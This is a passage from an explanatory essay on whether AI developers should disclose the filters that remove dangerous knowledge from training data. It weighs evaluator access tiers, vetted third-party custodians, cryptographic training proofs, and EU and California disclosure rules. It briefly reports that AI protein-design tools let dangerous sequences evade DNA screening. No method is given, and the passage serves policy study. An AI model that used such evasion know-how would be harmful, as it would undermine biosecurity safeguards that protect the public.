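Security specialists have a similar problem with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot argued that open models help organizations inspect their own software, but material that teaches a model to attack programs may also teach it to recognize weaknesses. Moonshot's published comparison measured successful attacks, so defenders can't use it to tell how many more flaws the released model would overlook.

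Disclosing the filtered topics would undo most of this loss. A hospital that knows its model was built without material on chemical weapons can tell its doctors to consult another source on poisoning. Hugging Face similarly argues that documentation in general can help people judge whether a system suits their purpose. Specialists whose work borders on a filtered topic might also want the filtering criteria, to find out whether the filter left in research on treatment. But publishing the model's scores in neighboring subjects could help them about as much and would help an attacker much less.

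For a closed model, O'Brien and colleagues propose restoring the missing knowledge to people who need it. The company could let only trusted users connect the model to a database on the filtered subject. But few specialists would apply for access if they didn't know that anything was missing.

### Why disclosure can fail

The case for openness assumes that disclosure leads to better filters or better-informed users. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in this kind of reasoning. The paper is mainly about privacy, copyright and data quality, but its objections apply to safety filters too.

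One problem is called the specification gap, a mismatch between the purpose of a disclosure and the information a company has to provide. For example, a general list of sources can't tell novelists whether a company trained a model on their books. They would need a way to submit a book and get a yes or no answer. Similarly, if a regulator asked a company only to describe its filtering, the company could truthfully reply that it had removed harmful content, without revealing mistakes like those Dodge and colleagues found in C4.

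The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes sure that companies disclose what they should and do so accurately. Shen and colleagues consider American nutrition labels a warning, though supporters of AI transparency often cite them as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that the labels on 48 percent of products misstated vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than food, because a laboratory can measure vitamins, but it is extremely hard to verify a company's description of its training data by examining only the finished model.

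Even accurate information may change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. American home buyers receive so many disclosure forms that they struggle to understand the risks, and predatory lending continues. Disclosure rules can also backfire. After the United States began requiring food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. AI developers under pressure to look careful might similarly claim to have filtered more topics than they really had, and outsiders would have trouble proving them wrong.

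The C4 study partly answers these objections. Most people who used models trained on C4 never had to read the word list, because researchers examined it for them. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend designing disclosures for such intermediaries, including journalists, academics and nonprofits. But C4 also shows that a discovery may change little. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to filter web text with word lists. Four years later, O'Brien and colleagues still filtered their pretraining data with a word list alone, although they used specialized terms and removed a document only if it included at least two of them.

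These objections are stronger against vague disclosure than against disclosure in general. If a company reports which topics it removed, what share of its data they made up, and how the model scored with and without the filter, outside specialists have specific claims to test, whereas they can test almost nothing if it says only "We filtered for safety."

### Commercial and legal reasons for silence

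Companies also have reasons unrelated to attackers for not disclosing their data. According to Hugging Face, they may see their choice of data as a competitive advantage, fear lawsuits over data they had no clear right to use, or give documentation a low priority. According to the memo, Google published everything needed to reproduce the training data for its T5 models in 2019, summaries for several models in 2021 and 2022, and only one sentence for PaLM 2 in 2023. Meta described the data for its first Llama model in some detail. After a copyright lawsuit mentioned one of the book collections it had used, Meta published only a paragraph on the data for Llama 2, plus a page of analysis on safety and bias.

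Shen and colleagues point out that an honest account of a company's training data may help people sue the company over copyright or privacy. If the penalty for disclosing too little is smaller than the likely cost of those lawsuits, the company may rationally choose to break a disclosure rule.

Openness also exposes a developer to criticism that its secretive competitors avoid. When *The Washington Post* examined what chatbots learn from, it analyzed C4 because it couldn't see the data behind ChatGPT. As a result, C4's faults are well known, though closed datasets may have faults that are as bad or worse. This gives companies another reason to keep their filtering secret, even if their filters are no more flawed than anyone else's.

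Bengio and colleagues accept that companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold information about their data, including intellectual property, competition and the security of the model. They warn that withholding it can also conceal problematic practices, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders see the same silence whatever the motive, so a company can present a commercial decision as a safety measure. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of how it had built the dataset, and readers could not tell how much each had mattered.

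What a company withholds can suggest its motives. A company concerned only about attackers has little reason to hide what share of its data a filter removed, or how the filter affected the model's ordinary abilities, because neither figure contains anything to train on. If it cites safety but also withholds these figures, it probably has other motives too. Its silence about a word list or classifier is harder to interpret, since both competitors and attackers could use them. Even if a company kept the word list for a weapons filter private only to stay ahead of competitors, the list would help an attacker just as much.

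## Who can be told more than the public, and what do the rules require?

A developer can show its filter to outside evaluators, vetted researchers, regulators or auditors and give the public only a summary. European rules follow this pattern for the most advanced models, at least for companies that sign a voluntary code. California's laws require less. Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish the criteria, tools or documents behind a weapons filter.

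### What evaluators need to know

AI companies increasingly let outside groups test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that these evaluators usually get too little access, information and time. Two of the five authors, Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper, also worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The paper proposes three grades of information about training data, and a company can choose among them depending on how much it fears a leak.

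| Grade | What evaluators learn about the training data | Closest level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Excluded topics and websites; risky topics that stayed in | Topics, and partly documents |
| Substantial | How much risky material the data contains, by language; an estimate of how much got past the filters | Topics, with amounts |
| Comprehensive | The rules for including and excluding text; the exact make-up of the data; supervised searches of it | Criteria |

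Excluded topics are in the lowest grade, so even a company that puts secrecy first would tell its evaluators which topics it excluded. Evaluators use this information to infer what a model may have learned and to judge safety measures that depend on the data. Suppose an evaluator asks the cake company's model for a layer cake recipe and gets nonsense. If the evaluator knows the company removed the recipes, they have a likely explanation and can spend the remaining time testing whether the gap lasts when someone trains the model further or gives it recipes to read.

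Evaluators often have little time to test a model. The British AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues suggest that better information can partly make up for a short test, although evaluators with only a few days can't use much of it.

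The estimate in the middle grade would be especially useful for judging a filter, since every filter misses something. But Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that appeared to have given evaluators more information about training data than the lowest grade includes. They relied on public information, so some companies may have shared more privately.

The lowest grade also includes the list of excluded websites, which seems riskier to share than topics because it helps people find the filtered text. Evaluators can look for gaps in a model's knowledge without the list, so a developer could reasonably withhold it or let evaluators read it only on the company's premises.

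### Keeping the information from leaking

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak secrets but describe ways it could happen. An evaluator could store files carelessly or misuse them. Someone who tests models for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards that other industries already use. A company can give evaluators accounts that expire, show each person only what the task requires, and log every file that anyone opens. Contracts can forbid evaluators from passing information on. For the most sensitive documents, the company can provide a reading room and an escort. These safeguards take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have few people with the right experience.

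These safeguards protect some levels of disclosure better than others. A company can stop an evaluator from copying forty thousand recipes, but it can't make the evaluator forget that they were for layer cakes. Broad topics are easy to remember and do little harm if they leak. Detailed criteria are riskier, because a specialist might remember an unusual technique after one reading.

### A third party that vets applicants

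A company that chooses its own evaluators also decides who learns about its filter. Researchers studying the screening of DNA orders left that decision to an outside organization. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check customers' requests for anything dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that freely available AI software could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software did not reliably recognize them. The team then helped develop fixes that greatly improved detection, and published the work in *Science* that October.

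The researchers followed the model of coordinated disclosure. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an essay by its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes ten months of confidential work with partners and a delay in publication until the fixes were in wide use. The team also had to decide whom to tell in the meantime. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. Under the test of marginal help, telling such people would add little to what they could already do.

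Publishing the paper posed another problem, because its data and methods might help someone evade screening. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint. The team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to working software.

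Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material if the danger passes, another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS closes, and an endowment pays the costs. Others have since proposed similar systems. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 report in which Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello propose setting access to biological AI tools according to each tool's risk.

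In 2012, the experts who met in Geneva over the bird flu papers saw no practical way to choose who should receive the full versions. The DNA team had much more time, since it began work in late 2023 and controlled its own publication date. An AI developer could likewise give its word list, its classifier and a sample of the removed documents to a nonprofit months before releasing a model. The people who made WMDP already use a simpler version of this arrangement for their document collection.

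The comparison has limits. The vetted researchers would need to finish before an open-weight model is released, when the developer could still correct the filter. A filter may also be valuable to competitors, so its custodian would have to protect commercial secrets as well as dangerous knowledge, and companies might not trust a nonprofit with both.

### Checking against a hidden list

In some cases, outsiders can use a list without seeing it. In 2019 the MIT Media Lab launched Secure DNA, which checks DNA orders against a database drawn from potential bioweapons. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that the system compares the orders with the database while both are encrypted. This keeps customers' research private and prevents anyone from mining the database for dangerous sequences. However, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening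 global DNA synthesis* warns that advances in protein design will gradually make screening less effective, since new designs need not resemble anything on a list.

Shen and colleagues describe a comparable service for training data, which they call membership access. An outsider submits a document and learns only whether the developer trained on it. A vaccine researcher could use it to find out whether a weapons filter had removed their papers. But outsiders would have trouble verifying the answers without seeing the data. An attacker who could ask unlimited questions might also learn a lot about what the developer considered dangerous, so the developer would have to limit the number of questions or vet the people asking.

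Shen and colleagues also discuss access to part of the data. An auditor who could read a random sample of the removed documents could estimate how many were harmless, much as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. The developer would have to publish only the estimate.

### Proving what a model learned from

All of these arrangements require the public to trust the developer or whoever examines its filter. Cryptographers are working on ways to reduce the need for that trust. In outline, the approach Shen and colleagues describe has three steps.

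1. Before training, the developer computes a short code from the whole dataset and publishes it. This works like a sealed envelope, because the code doesn't reveal the data but the developer can't change the data later without changing the code.
2. During training, the developer produces a mathematical proof that every adjustment of the weights used only data from the sealed set.
3. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data.

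A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To show that it had filtered the data, the developer would need a further proof that no document in the sealed set scored above the filter's cut-off. It could keep the filter's word list and classifier secret by sealing them too. But outsiders would then learn only that the developer had applied some filter to everything. A filter that caught nothing would pass the same check, so an expert would still have to examine the filter.

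These methods are far from practical for large models. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Kimi K3 has about 280,000 times as many, and pretraining takes a great many steps. A method from 2021 takes less computation. The developer saves snapshots during training so that a checker can repeat some of the steps and compare the results. But the developer has to reveal the training data for those steps to the checker. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 paper by Congyu Fang and colleagues, describes other weaknesses of the method.

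Another route is for the developer to train the model on secure hardware, a protected part of a computer that would produce a signed record of the program it ran. Shen and colleagues list training modern models this way as a research topic. Charnock and colleagues similarly conclude that tools for private access must become more efficient and less burdensome before people can rely on them at scale.

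Even a practical cryptographic proof would cover only exact text, so a developer could prove that it never used a particular document even though the data contained a close paraphrase. Shen and colleagues also cite a finding that language models can reproduce passages that never appeared verbatim in their training data, by combining fragments of other text. A proof about the data therefore can't replace tests of what the model can do.

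### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight models, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary, including a short section on removed material. In that section, developers must describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content, for instance with keywords or classifiers, but they don't have to reveal specific internal practices or trade secrets.

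This section of the form hardly applies to most weapons filters. Its examples are child abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorized use of protected works. Some instructions for making weapons might count as terrorist content, but a scientific paper on how a virus spreads is normally legal. A developer that removed thousands of such papers could apparently fill in the form correctly without mentioning them.

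Other parts of the form give outsiders indirect clues. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and the websites that supplied the most text (for a large company, the top 10 percent of domain names). A reader might notice that a well-known scientific site was missing from the list, but couldn't tell whether the developer had removed it for safety, left it out to respect the owner's wishes, or never collected it.

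The notice allows companies to withhold details for commercial reasons and does not discuss the risk that a description could help an attacker. That omission may not matter, because the notice requires companies to disclose so little about removals. A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission set August 2, 2026, as the start of enforcement and gave companies until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

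The European code of practice goes much further. Companies can sign it voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The chapter lists filtering training data first among possible safety measures, although its example concerns undesirable behavior, not knowledge of weapons.

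By the time a model goes on the market, a company that signs must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report describing all the model's safety measures and their limitations. The company can't black out any of the report unless national security law requires it. It must also keep a more detailed description for at least ten years and hand it over on request. The AI Office can therefore find out a good deal about a filter, though the chapter doesn't specify whether a "detailed description" would include the word list or the classifier.

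The public gets less information, because companies have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can skip it for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. They may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine a safety measure. A company that believed its filtering criteria would help attackers could use the second exception to keep them private. The company decides what to cut from the public version, but the AI Office can compare that version with the full report.

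Evaluators may be entitled to more information than the public. Charnock and colleagues read an appendix to the code as requiring companies to give evaluation teams the training data itself when that suits the risk and the testing method. They admit that the code leaves room for disagreement about what access is appropriate.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists enforcement powers that the Commission was due to gain in August 2026, including requesting information, accessing models and recalling them. A recall would do little about an open-weight model after its release. Requesting information and accessing models would be more useful, especially before a release.

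### What California requires

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data online. Among other things, the summary must state whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had removed hazardous material to make the model safer, which hardly goes beyond the first level of disclosure. The law has no exception for details that might help attackers, but it doesn't require developers to disclose such details either.

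Shen and colleagues show how the law became so general. The bill originally required a description of the data, but lawmakers changed this to a high-level summary after critics raised concerns about trade secrets and unclear definitions. Lawmakers also didn't put any particular agency in charge of enforcement. The state's attorney general can probably sue under California's unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

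SB 53, another California law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. It doesn't specifically require them to disclose what they removed from the training data, but a company that relies on filtering might well describe it in either document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample from an organization that evaluates AI systems, draws on both the European code and SB 53 and lists data filtering as a safety measure.

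SB 53 allows developers to redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The requirement to explain redactions could be the most useful provision for filters in either California law, because a company would have to say whether it was withholding details for commercial reasons or for safety. It could still give a false reason, but investigators could later check that reason against the full text. The European code's provision on public summaries doesn't require companies to explain their cuts.

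### The American auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement carries out part of the voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

An auditor could make many of the checks that outsiders can't, such as comparing the filter with the company's records, reading a sample of the removed documents and confirming that the company used the filter on the model it released. But the new auditors might not do any of this. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and audits that focus on management procedures might never examine the training data.

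The agreement also leaves out many developers of open-weight models, including Moonshot, so the American auditors will not check what Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Comparing the options

| Arrangement | What stays hidden from the public | What someone can check | Who is left out | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators chosen by the company | Everything the company doesn't publish | Whether the model lacks the knowledge, and for how long | Researchers the company doesn't choose | The company |
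| Vetting by a third party | Sensitive data and tools | Mistakes in the filter | People whose applications fail | An expert committee |
| Mathematical proof | The data and the filter | That the developer used the filter it sealed | Nobody | Nobody has to |
| Report to the EU's AI Office | Details that could weaken a safety measure | The company's account of its safety measures | Everyone outside the AI Office | The code's terms |
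| Public summary (EU template, AB 2013) | Nearly everything about a weapons filter | Very little | Nobody | Lawmakers |
| Outside auditors | Probably most of what they see | Depends on standards still to come | Everyone but the auditors | The company, under those standards |

The arrangements that exclude nobody are either impractical for large models or give outsiders little to check. Those that restrict access could complement one another. Evaluators can measure a model's knowledge, but they may never see the filter. Vetted researchers can find a filter's mistakes, but they can't confirm that the company used that filter unless they also see its records. An auditor or regulator can examine those records but may lack the specialist knowledge to recognize a badly drawn boundary between dangerous and harmless biology.

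### Does vetting favor the well-connected?

Critics can object that vetted access favors people who already have standing. IBBIS asks applicants for their affiliation, which is easy for a professor at a famous university and awkward for an independent researcher. Someone at a small institute far from the centers of AI research may not know anyone who could vouch for them. A company that chooses its own evaluators may also prefer groups that it has worked with before and that are unlikely to embarrass it. The researchers who found the faults in C4 didn't need Google's permission, and a committee might have rejected some of them. A journalist would probably struggle to get a weapons filter from a biosecurity committee.

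Supporters of vetting can reply that without it, outsiders would usually get no access to dangerous material at all. Companies publish so little about their weapons filters that giving access to even a small group of vetted researchers would be an improvement. The unfairness also matters less if vetting applies only to the hazardous details. A company can tell everyone the broad topics it filtered, the share of data it removed and the model's test scores, and reserve the filtering criteria and tools for vetted researchers.

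A custodian can also make the selection fairer. It can judge applicants by their purpose and how well they protect files, publish how many it refuses and why, and let people without a secure laboratory work under supervision on its computers. IBBIS has an advantage over a company here because it has no product whose reputation a critical finding could damage.

This reply is reasonably convincing about fairness but less convincing about finding mistakes. A committee of biosecurity experts may well choose researchers who think much as the filter's designers did. Those researchers might check carefully for dangerous papers that the filter missed but overlook poison treatment guidelines that it wrongly removed. A custodian could reduce this problem by reserving places for people whose work the filter might damage, such as toxicologists, vaccine researchers and engineers who defend computer networks.
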